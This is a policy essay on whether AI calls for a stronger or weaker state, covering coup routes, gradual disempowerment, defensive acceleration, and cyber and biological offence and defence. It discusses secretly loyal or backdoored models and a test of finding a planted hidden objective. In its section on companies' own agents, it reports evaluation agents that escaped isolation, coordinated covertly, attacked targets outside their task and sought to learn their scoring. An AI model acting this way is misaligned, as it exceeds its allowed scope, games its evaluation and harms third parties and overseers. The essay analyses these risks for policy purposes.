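- AI could be secretly loyal to someone. The head of a leading AI company might have its AI researchers build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. An army could eventually buy weapons that pass every security test and still obey him.
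- A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Once AI can do AI research, a company's leaders no longer need to share their best models with human researchers. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months after that point. A small lead over competitors could then become very large.

Researchers have already trained models with hidden goals, so the second of these is less far-fetched than it may sound. Davidson and colleagues describe a test in which several teams tried to find an objective that researchers had planted in a model. Teams with access to the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. The deception in today's models is basic, and it would currently be very hard to plant a sophisticated loyalty in a prominent model without anyone noticing. Still,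 the test suggests that inspectors will need much more than the ability to question a model.

These developments could lead to a seizure of power in several ways.

| Route | How it could happen | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military AI must obey both the law and the head of state, has no clear rule for conflicts between them, and follows an illegal order | The armed forces widely use autonomous weapons |
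| Secret loyalty | Weapons appear to obey the army but serve someone outside the chain of command | The armed forces widely use autonomous weapons, and inspectors miss the hidden loyalty |
| Hacking | A small group disables some military systems and takes control of others | The group has far better hacking tools than everyone else, and many weapons share the same flaws |
| Secret build-up | AI designs weapons and robots manufacture them for a private force | The work needs no human employees who could report it |
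| Conventional coup, or gradual removal of checks | A leader uses AI to plan strategy, spread propaganda, prosecute opponents selectively and replace reluctant officials | The leader has much better AI than the opposition. Autonomous weapons are not necessary |

People attempting a coup would not need to control a whole army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981, because other forces did not intervene. Such coups have been rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Autonomous weapons might remove this safeguard by replacing the soldiers who would resist a coup.

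The best objection is that engineers could build AI to refuse illegal orders. A machine that refused every time would be a better safeguard than a conscript who is afraid to disobey. Davidson and colleagues recommend this but point out that it would be hard to do. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires. An AI system might have little information beyond what its commander provides, so it could be easier to fool than a soldier who reads the news. Military leaders may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse their orders. A leader who controls the developers could have the safeguard removed, though this would be harder to do quietly if the law required the safeguard and several institutions had to agree to remove it.

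A weak state would not solve the problem either. Company executives are among the people most likely to be able to stage an AI-enabled coup, and Davidson and colleagues think they pose the greatest risk of secret loyalties. A government that couldn't inspect their companies would have little chance of stopping them. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends more government oversight of AI developers, with technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, make sure that nobody can command enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid merging AI development into a single project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks.

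*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require anyone to plot a coup. It starts from the sociologist Charles Tilly's account of how European states came to serve their citizens. Rulers needed money and men to fight wars. Taking them by force was expensive and provoked resistance, so rulers bargained and over time conceded representation, legal protections and public services. On this view, a government looks after its citizens partly because it needs them, and not only because they vote.

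AI could weaken this dependence in three areas:

- Taxes: If AI produces most of a country's output, the government can live on taxes from AI companies. It then has less reason to educate people or help them to become productive.
- Security: Unlike police and soldiers, automated forces have no relatives in the crowd, and better surveillance could stop a protest before it begins.
- Law: Officials and judges use discretion when they apply rules. If AI drafts and interprets the law, it may become too complicated for people to challenge without help from another AI system.

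The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He argues that advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolution. If production and military power no longer depended on the size of a country's population, its elites would have little reason to keep public education or pay a basic income. He considers this scenario unlikely but catastrophic.

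The nearest existing example is the "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and soldiers without taxing the public much, and they tend to be less accountable. The evidence for this "resource curse" is disputed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to cause dictatorship. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive a change in the source of revenue. However, Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its police, courts and oil platforms. AI could remove the need for taxpayers, workers and soldiers at the same time, which has not happened in any oil state.

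Companies, newspapers and public opinion may also fail to keep an automated state in check. Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can work in either direction. For decades, for example, the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Businesses and the media would face the same pressure as governments to replace people with AI, so they too might become less responsive to the public.

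Whether this argument applies depends on how a government gains its new capacity. It counts against replacing soldiers, tax inspectors and judges with AI, even if elections and courts remain, because doing so removes people who can check the government by refusing illegal orders. It doesn't count against hiring 500 more people to inspect AI companies, since they would strengthen the state and could also refuse such orders.

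### The record of killing

Many libertarians think the state's history is reason enough not to trust it with AI. *The Threats of AI Come from the State*, a Mises Wire commentary, criticizes AI experts for worrying about "bad actors" without ever naming the state, which it says has the worst record. The commentary gives no figures, but the political scientist R. J. Rummel spent years trying to count the victims of states.

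In *Death by Government* (1994), Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987. He called this "democide", which covers genocide, political killings and deaths from deliberately lethal conditions such as those in labour camps. It excludes soldiers killed in battle, whom he put at fewer than 40 million. He later raised his total to about 262 million, partly by adding deaths under colonial rule and partly by blaming Mao Zedong's government for the famine of 1958 to 1962.

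Many scholars think the figures are too high. Rummel did little archival research and instead collected published estimates, worked out a low and a high total, and chose a figure between them. If many of the published estimates are exaggerated, his figure will be too. The historian Tomislav Dulić found this problem in Rummel's figure of more than a million deaths under Tito in Yugoslavia, which was based on weak sources. The disagreement is larger over the Soviet Union, where Rummel attributed nearly 43 million deaths to Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on work done since the Soviet archives opened, puts the number deliberately killed at about six million, or nine million including foreseeable deaths from hunger, deportation and the camps.

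The comparison with private groups still holds after these corrections. On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people, a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, and thousands more needed treatment. The cult had its own chemical plant and trained chemists. Rummel's original total averages more than 5,000 deaths a day over 88 years. Even if the true figure were a quarter of that, governments would have killed about 1,300 people a day, roughly a hundred times as many as died in the Tokyo attack.

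But private groups may have killed fewer people because they lacked the means. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill far more than it did. Its sarin was impure, and its members spread it by piercing plastic bags with umbrella tips. Its earlier attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin apparently killed nobody. If AI supplied the missing expertise, the 1995 death toll would be a poor guide to how many people a future attack might kill.

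A catastrophe that met Bostrom's threshold of killing 15% of the world's population would have killed almost 1.2 billion people in 2019. Rummel's original total for killings by governments averages 1.9 million deaths a year. By a rough calculation, a chance of about 1 in 600 each year that a private group causes a catastrophe of Bostrom's size would match that average in expected deaths. Nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower, and the historical record can't settle it, because no private group has ever had the means to kill so many people.

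Opponents reply that governments will get the new technology too. A dictatorship with AI-designed weapons and automated police could kill more people than any past government did, so it would be a mistake to raise our estimate of the risk from terrorists but not from governments. However, the historical record of deaths caused by governments leaves out the deaths they prevented, for example by suppressing feuds and private armies. It is evidence of what governments can do, but only partial evidence of whether people are safer with strong ones.

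Rummel attributed about 138 million of the 169 million deaths to totalitarian regimes and only about 2 million to democracies, mostly foreigners killed in war. He argued that governments kill more when nobody can restrain them. In Mann's terms, this is evidence against despotic power, but it isn't a reason to oppose a tax office or a safety inspectorate that has to answer to a court.

### The libertarian case against political control

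Other libertarian arguments don't depend on mass killing or coups. Adam Thierer makes several in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a response to Senator Sanders's ownership plan and to reports that the Trump administration had discussed taking shares in AI companies. He objects that under either approach, politicians rather than competition would decide which companies and technologies succeed.

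Thierer sees markets as a way to find out what works. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago, and he doubts officials would have picked them. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* makes a similar argument, based on the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that no panel of officials could match the knowledge spread across a free society.

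Thierer also expects companies to capture the officials who oversee them. He cites Alfred Kahn, an economist who wrote in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the only way to help passengers was to abolish the agency, and he worked with Congress to do so.

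AI systems increasingly shape what people read and write, and Thierer's last concern is that a government with influence over them could favour some views and suppress others. He says that the head of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about the president. He also points to the government's special stake in U.S. Steel, which it used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials could use a similar stake in an AI company, he argues, to pressure it over its models' output.

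These arguments are strong against public ownership and licensing rules that protect large companies from new competitors, but weaker on catastrophic risk. When the Civil Aeronautics Board failed, passengers paid too much for tickets, but a failure to stop a dangerous model could be much worse and impossible to reverse. Competition can correct a bad product after people have tried it, which is too late if the product helps someone start a pandemic.

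Thierer accepts broad-based taxes and "generally applicable regulations", meaning rules that apply to everyone rather than to companies that officials select. But he also lists review procedures, licensing and compliance mandates among the harms of nationalization. It is therefore unclear whether he would accept a law that required every developer to pass a safety inspection before releasing a powerful model, since the law would apply to everyone but would also impose a review procedure.

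### Tabarrok's reply to Bostrom

In a reply to Bostrom, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok accepts, for the sake of argument, that some future invention could devastate civilization and that preventing this is all that matters. He still thinks a surveillance state would probably do more harm than good.

Tabarrok's main objection is that a government with the power to prevent a disaster won't necessarily use it to do so. Economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet almost every country pays them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A government that watched everyone could stay rich and powerful without stopping pandemics, and it might even create them to keep its position. Tabarrok would rather leave most decisions about technology to individuals, because competition limits their mistakes and other people will be trying something different.

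He also denies that surveillance is the only protection. Good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems might stop an engineered virus, depending partly on cost. A virus that costs $5 per infection is less frightening if a vaccine costs $1 per dose. Slowing technology down could delay such defences as well as the weapon.

Defenders of Bostrom answer that his claim covers only technologies that would devastate civilization by default, so it wouldn't apply to an engineered virus that vaccines or masks could contain. They also point out that inventing a defence is only the first step. A vaccine, for example, has to reach billions of people in time, even though the virus may need to be released only once.

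This answer defends Bostrom's claim only for the worst technologies, and it leaves open whether AI will produce one. It also doesn't resolve Tabarrok's objection about motives. Even if a technology were so dangerous that only near-perfect surveillance could contain it, people would still need a way to make the government use that surveillance against the danger rather than against them.

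## Spreading defences instead of central control

Tabarrok points out that vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered virus without surveillance. Following this reasoning, supporters of a third position want to make hospitals, software and people harder to attack, and to keep AI in many hands so that no government or company has to control it. In the interception example, attempts would be less likely to succeed, so the police would no longer have to catch nearly everyone.

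### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls his version "d/acc", for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. "Differential" means developing protective technologies faster than harmful ones, instead of speeding up or slowing down everything. *d/acc* (2025) adds that the protection must not depend on giving central authorities more power. Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, and gives democratic Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all that ends in rule by the strongest. Hobbes also feared such a war, but Buterin wants to prevent it by making attacks fail rather than by relying on a sovereign to keep the peace, as Hobbes proposed.

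Buterin illustrates this with a story set in 2042. A dangerous new virus appears, and within a day people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. Most rely on the filters and ventilation already in their buildings. About 60% also wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. As a result, each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak ends in two months. People share their test data with cryptographic protections that make it hard to use the data for another purpose.

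Somebody has to pay for the filters and testers. Buterin admits that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models, so he proposes new ways of funding projects that benefit everyone. One is quadratic funding, which tops up donations, favouring projects with many small donors. He concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. A government can pay for such things out of taxes, and he doesn't show that donors could match that funding.

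His main objection to central control is that the centre is often the source of the danger, and his examples come from Covid. Governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them, which he thinks may have caused the pandemic, though its origin is still disputed. The World Health Organization then took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. He cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an extreme case of what people who care about defence but not decentralisation propose.

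Critics in AI safety told Buterin that these defences would take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only a few years away. He found this the most compelling argument against his earlier essay. His first answer is to make the people who use, deploy or develop AI legally liable. He would also consider liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe, which would push them to secure it.

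This last idea would give a hospital a strong reason to protect its network, but it would also punish a victim. A poor hospital might not be able to afford the security or the damages. Liability also does little to deter people who don't expect to survive their own attack, or armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely cause of a disaster with superintelligence.

### Resilience against nonproliferation

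In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position by different reasoning. They reject *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open-weight models. They prefer *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm.

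Phishing shows why they would put the main defences outside the AI model. An attacker might use AI to read an employee's social media profiles and then write a convincing email. Neither task is malicious in itself, and a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message.

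Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation is brittle, because it can fail all at once if someone leaks a model or finds a cheaper way to train one. A society that relied on it would have neglected its other defences. If everyone depends on a few approved models, a flaw in one affects everybody, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. It compares AI with earlier security tools. Fuzzers, which feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, have found flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download them, and they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access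 to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions caused harm, including a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

They also cite encryption as a precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The example shows that governments can misjudge a technology, but encryption is mainly defensive, so the example is weaker evidence about a model that can also carry out an attack.

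Resilience still needs a capable state. Kapoor and Narayanan want the government to fund security for schools, hospitals and power grids, build early warning systems and coordinate many agencies. They concede the US government is bad at this kind of work, and think this is one reason quick action by the president looks attractive. In Mann's terms, they are asking for more infrastructural power while trying to avoid despotic power.

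They also admit that some of their policies could backfire. Releasing open-weight models and having several regulators compete would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, although nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released.

On TVW, a Washington State public-affairs channel, Meta's former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun called "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because he thinks AI will determine what information reaches people. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he wants many AI assistants built on an open model, for the same reason that a democracy needs many newspapers. He compares restrictions on AI to attempts by the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire to resist the printing press.

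Hammond uses the same comparison with the printing press to argue that AI will cause upheaval and that states will have to grow stronger to contain it. Both accounts could be right, since printing could have spread knowledge and also helped to start wars. But a book needs a reader who can act on it, while an AI agent can carry out some of the steps itself. LeCun is less troubled by this because he sees no path from today's language models to human-level intelligence, but they don't need to reach that level to break into a hospital's network.

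AI companies also have an interest in this dispute. LeCun accuses Anthropic and others of lobbying to make open source illegal. On the other side, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* calls a "balance of power" the foundation of safety, and Meta has released open-weight models. Neither company is neutral, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

### Patches and pathogens

The *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether a good defence exists and how easily that defence can reach the people who need it. Software flaws and engineered viruses differ on all three points.

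| Question | A flaw in widely used software | An engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often, since flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find | Less often, since it may take a scientific discovery |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually. A patch often takes weeks and removes the flaw completely | Sometimes. HIV still has no vaccine |
| How does the defence reach people? | Often through an automatic update | Through factories, clinics and people's willingness to use it |
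| What happens in the meantime? | Operators can disconnect machines and restore them | The virus keeps copying itself from person to person |

Spreading knowledge and tools is therefore a better policy for software than for pathogens. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues for containment, would spread dual-use technology widely where defence has the advantage, but not where attackers could use it to cause a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

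Some defences work against almost any airborne virus, which is why Buterin emphasises clean air so much. Whether they are enough to stop an outbreak depends on how contagious the virus is. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If filters halve that number and 60% of people take precautions that work perfectly, each infected person infects an average of 0.6 others (3 × 0.5 × 0.4), and the outbreak dies out. If each would otherwise infect ten others, the same measures leave the average at 2, and new cases double with each round of infection.

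Kapoor and Narayanan would instead stop a biological attack earlier. They point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Bostrom recommends much the same. So in biology, supporters of resilience rely partly on central control, though of laboratory supplies rather than AI.

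Defenders don't have the advantage in all software either. A browser that updates itself may be safe within days, but a power station can't always shut down to install a patch, and some equipment runs on software whose developer has gone out of business. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that critical infrastructure is at a clear disadvantage for these reasons.

### What happened when defenders got the better model

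In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The model was far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 organisations that had access with Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded.

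The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, each adding about 36 a month, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Publishing so many flaws might have helped attackers, but Mosk found no sign of this. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure had been 1.4% and fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese companies. It fell because companies disclosed many more flaws while the number exploited did not change. This is good evidence that the disclosures did no harm, but it doesn't show that attacks became rarer.

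Mosk could see when a company released a patch but not whether customers installed it. He also compared companies that Anthropic had chosen with companies under different national disclosure rules, although a shorter comparison with large companies outside China gave similar results.

Other research is less encouraging. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models in five software environments that had never been public, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. The models scored higher at repair than at attack in two environments and lower in three. In 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18%), a repair stopped the first attack but a different attack then succeeded.

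Finding flaws faster also helps only if people can fix them. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair work as a queue. If an organisation learns of 100 flaws a month and can fix 80, its backlog reaches 240 after a year. The model also assumes that overloaded staff get worse at choosing what to fix first, and that attackers need less and less time to use what they find. The companies in Project Glasswing avoided such a backlog, but they include some of the world's richest software makers, which have far more engineers than a county hospital.

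*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends this worry to whole countries. A country can face attackers who use the best models while its own defenders can't afford them, or while another government has cut off their access. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 LeCun condemned the United States for blocking foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos 5.

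Project Glasswing therefore fits each side only in part. It strengthened defences, as Buterin, Kapoor and Narayanan would like, but it relied on one company keeping a powerful model from nearly everyone else. If Anthropic had published the model on the first day, attackers would have had it too, and defenders would have lost their head start. Mosk's results support giving defenders access first, but they don't show what an open release would have done.

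### How much time restrictions can buy

A head start lasts only until open-weight models catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan say that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most, but they give no measurement to support this. Current scores show a gap but not how long it lasts. In September 2026, Xiaomi said that MiMo-V2.6-Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 46.3 on a general index of AI ability, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). Later that month, the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis, gave the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, a score of 58.

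The gap in hacking ability can also be larger than general scores indicate. Mosk cites a US government test of how well models exploit software flaws, on which Mythos Preview scored 57.2. The best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time scored 40.7 and 38.1. As long as companies hold back their most dangerous models, someone who relies on downloadable models may be further behind the frontier than a comparison of public models suggests.

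A delay of a few months helps defenders more in software than in biology. Anthropic says its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month of Project Glasswing, and patches often take only weeks to write, so even a short delay can protect a lot of software. It does little against a new pathogen unless governments use the time to install filters and screen DNA orders. The first Covid vaccines took most of a year to reach the public after scientists published the virus's genome, and nobody can start on a vaccine for a virus that an attacker has not yet designed. Those who want to contain biological capabilities therefore need containment to last much longer.

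Governments still have some control through hardware, because companies train frontier models in large data centres full of specialised chips, and these are much easier to find than a file on a laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this control to weaken as training becomes cheaper, and Buterin notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 model for only about $6 million. He also guesses that laptops will be able to do what today's supercomputers do in about five years. Access to chips limits who can train a new frontier model and how many copies anyone can run at once, but a government can't use it to withdraw a model that people already have.

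Buterin would still support hardware controls in an emergency if he became convinced that liability was not enough. He describes industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all sign an approval each week. Consumer devices would be exempt. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Each approval would cover every industrial chip or none, so a government could not quietly exempt its own army.

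Buterin's scheme is a clever way to create a strong power without letting its holder pick favourites. But all three signatures are required, so any one of the bodies could shut down most of the world's AI on its own. Buterin treats the scheme as a stopgap while people build better defences. He is very wary of central control, but would accept some of it if the danger were close enough.

### Can a novice use AI to make a pathogen?

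The case for containment is strongest in biology, so it matters how much AI helps people in a real laboratory. In a randomized trial reported by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and the others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

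This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn anyone into a virologist in 2025, and supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point about practical skill. It can't rule out a smaller effect. If the groups were about equal in size, only four people finished in one and five in the other. By a rough calculation, those numbers are compatible with AI nearly tripling the success rate or cutting it by more than three quarters.

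The trial also tested the people whom AI may help least. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that published knowledge is most useful to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. In biology, that might mean a graduate student rather than someone with no laboratory experience. Models have also improved since 2025. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of its own product, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with a 2026 model.

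### When the attacker is a company's own agent

During tests, AI companies' own agents carried out some of the best documented AI intrusions of 2026. These cases don't match the usual assumption in the debate between containment and resilience, where people take the attacker to be a person who wants to do harm.

The largest incident took place in July, when OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation would score them.

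Anthropic had similar failures. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, and a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems. The UK AI Security Institute later tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in a simulation with the company's hacking filters switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

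These cases don't show that companies' agents cause more harm than criminals do, since AI developers keep detailed records of their tests and criminals don't publish records of their crimes. People have also used Claude to rob companies and spy on officials. Most of the agents were taking part in hacking exercises, so they had instructions to attack something, though not the targets they hit.

The incidents weaken the assumption that the danger grows only with the number of malicious people. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to attack Hugging Face, so neither deterrence nor surveillance of the public would have prevented the attack, though inspectors at a few companies might have. To reduce this risk, a state would need technical experts and the right to enter those companies, which is far less than Bostrom's Panopticon requires.

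Buterin could cite the incidents as evidence that the centre is itself a source of danger. They also support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the same defences work against human attackers and misbehaving AI, since securing a server helps protect it from both. But the damage in these cases happened during the tests, which counts against another part of *AI as Normal Technology*, the expectation that a misbehaving system will fail early tests long before it can do serious damage.

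They also make it riskier to release the most capable models openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have large security teams and still lost control of their agents. If anyone could download equally capable models, more people would run them with less supervision, and some would unintentionally cause intrusions. Most could not afford to run 1,200 agents at once, so limits on computing power would still matter. But inspecting a few companies would no longer be enough, and hospitals and other likely targets would have to rely much more on their own defences.

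## The case for strengthening state and society together

Better defences would still leave governments with work to do, such as paying for hospital security and inspecting AI companies, and someone would have to keep those governments in check. People who hold the fourth position want society to grow stronger along with the state. They draw on *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people are free only where state and society are both powerful and neither dominates the other.

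### Three kinds of Leviathan

Acemoglu and Robinson borrow Hobbes's name for the state and apply it to three main types:

- An *absent Leviathan* is too weak to keep order or provide services. Sometimes society keeps it weak. Acemoglu (2015), in *Political Economy of State Building*, gives the examples of the Tiv of precolonial Nigeria, whose customs made it hard for anyone to accumulate power, and Lebanon, where religious communities hold power themselves.
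- A *despotic Leviathan* dominates a society that can't resist it, as in China.
- A *shackled Leviathan* is a strong state facing a society strong enough to control it, as in much of western and northern Europe.

On a graph with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's power on the vertical axis, shackled Leviathans lie in a band around the diagonal called the narrow corridor. Countries above the corridor are despotic, and countries below it have states too weak to govern.

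A country stays in the corridor only if both sides keep growing. When the state gains a new power, people organise to control it, and their demands push the state to become more capable. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. (Mann used the same name for a different purpose.)

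### How the race works

Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. It has two players, society and the elite who control the state. Each has a stock of strength between 0 and 1. The state's strength, *s*, is its ability to tax, administer and enforce. Society's strength, *x*, is people's ability to organise and act together, for example through votes, protests and strikes. The model works as follows:

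1. Each side's strength decays at a constant rate, δ, unless the side invests in it.
2. Investment costs more when a side's strength is below a threshold, γ, because the first tax offices or national associations are the hardest to build.
3. The two sides compete for power. The elite win if *s* is at least as large as *x* plus a random number that represents luck. The winner takes all the country's income.
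4. Each side invests until the benefit of a little more strength equals its cost.

The benefit is the increase in a side's chance of winning, written *h*(*s* − *x*). It is largest when the two sides are equal, because a little extra strength can decide a close contest but rarely changes a lopsided one. A side grows when

*h*(*s* − *x*) > *c*′(δ) + max(γ − own strength, 0)

where *c*′(δ) is the marginal cost of investing just enough to offset decay. The last term is the extra cost for a side below the threshold.

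A made-up example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the benefit is 1 minus the gap between the two sides, *c*′(δ) is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.35.

| Society at the start | State at the start | What happens first | Society at the end | State at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | The state's benefit (0.5) is below its cost (0.55), so it shrinks | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | The benefit (0.7) exceeds both sides' costs, so both grow | 1 | 1 |
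| 0.2 | 0.6 | The benefit (0.6) exceeds both sides' costs, so both grow | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Society's benefit (0.4) is below its cost (0.45), so it shrinks | 0 | 0.7 |

Acemoglu and Robinson prove that, under their assumptions, the model has three stable outcomes of this kind, which they call weak, inclusive and despotic states. In *Political Economy of Weak States*, Acemoglu (2017) matches these to the absent, shackled and despotic Leviathans.

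The despotic state reaches a strength of 0.7, compared with 1 for the inclusive state, because an elite with no serious rival has less reason to invest. This fits Mann's judgement that wartime Britain mobilised more fully than the dictatorships did.

The example also suggests that whether a stronger state is good or bad depends on where a country starts. Adding 0.2 to the state's strength turns the first row into the second and saves a country from having almost no government. AI could have that effect, but it could also turn the third row into the fourth, where the same increase destroys society's ability to resist.

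Acemoglu and Robinson show that if both sides care enough about the future, they reach the balanced outcome from any starting point, because even the weaker side thinks it worthwhile to rebuild its strength. But they consider impatience more realistic, because an elite may die out or lose its state in a war.

### Switzerland and Prussia

Switzerland is Acemoglu and Robinson's example of a country that entered the corridor. In 1291 men from three mountain communities, Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden, swore to defend one another, settle their disputes and reject any judge who had bought his office or came from outside. Their local assemblies already let men take part directly in government. When the Habsburgs, who claimed authority over them, tried to restore control, Swiss forces defeated them at Morgarten in 1315 and Sempach in 1386. Delegates from the growing confederation met regularly from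 1415, and the Treaty of Westphalia recognised its independence in 1648. The threat of war had persuaded communities that valued their independence to accept some central authority.

War had the opposite effect on Brandenburg-Prussia, which Acemoglu and Robinson think began in or near the corridor. Frederick William came to power in 1640, during the Thirty Years War, and wanted a stronger army. To pay for it he had to negotiate taxes with the Estates, the assemblies that represented his territories. In 1653 he obtained 530,000 thalers over six years and exempted the nobility from tax in return. He also won the right to collect the money himself, so he could start building a bureaucracy. Two years later he created a war commissary that combined tax collection with military organisation, and he then taxed without the Estates' consent. They tried to resist together, but he used force and had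 leading members intimidated or arrested.

The Estates agreed to the tax when they still had the power to refuse taxes, which they later lost. Their mistake was to give up control of the officials who collected it. A legislature could make a similar mistake by approving an AI system for the government without keeping the means to inspect or stop it.

Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that taxes took about 10% of national income in Switzerland around 1860, compared with 5% in Prussia. This supports their claim that balanced states become stronger, but the Swiss estimate is rough because they have a historical figure only for the central government, about 1.8%, and infer the rest partly from the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018.

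### How AI could push a country out

Bullock and colleagues apply the theory to AGI and expect pressure towards both edges of the corridor. Governments could use AGI to monitor and control people, while private groups could use it to escape or overwhelm the state. In an interview for Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, Hammond describes AI as a shock that strengthens both sides, because it helps security agencies collect data and could give individuals the power of "a CIA or a Mossad agent."

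But giving individuals more power does not necessarily strengthen society in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, which is society's ability to act together. An extortion gang that shuts down a hospital weakens the state without making people better able to act together or hold the state to account. Spreading AI widely therefore strengthens society only if people use it to organise, investigate or defend themselves.

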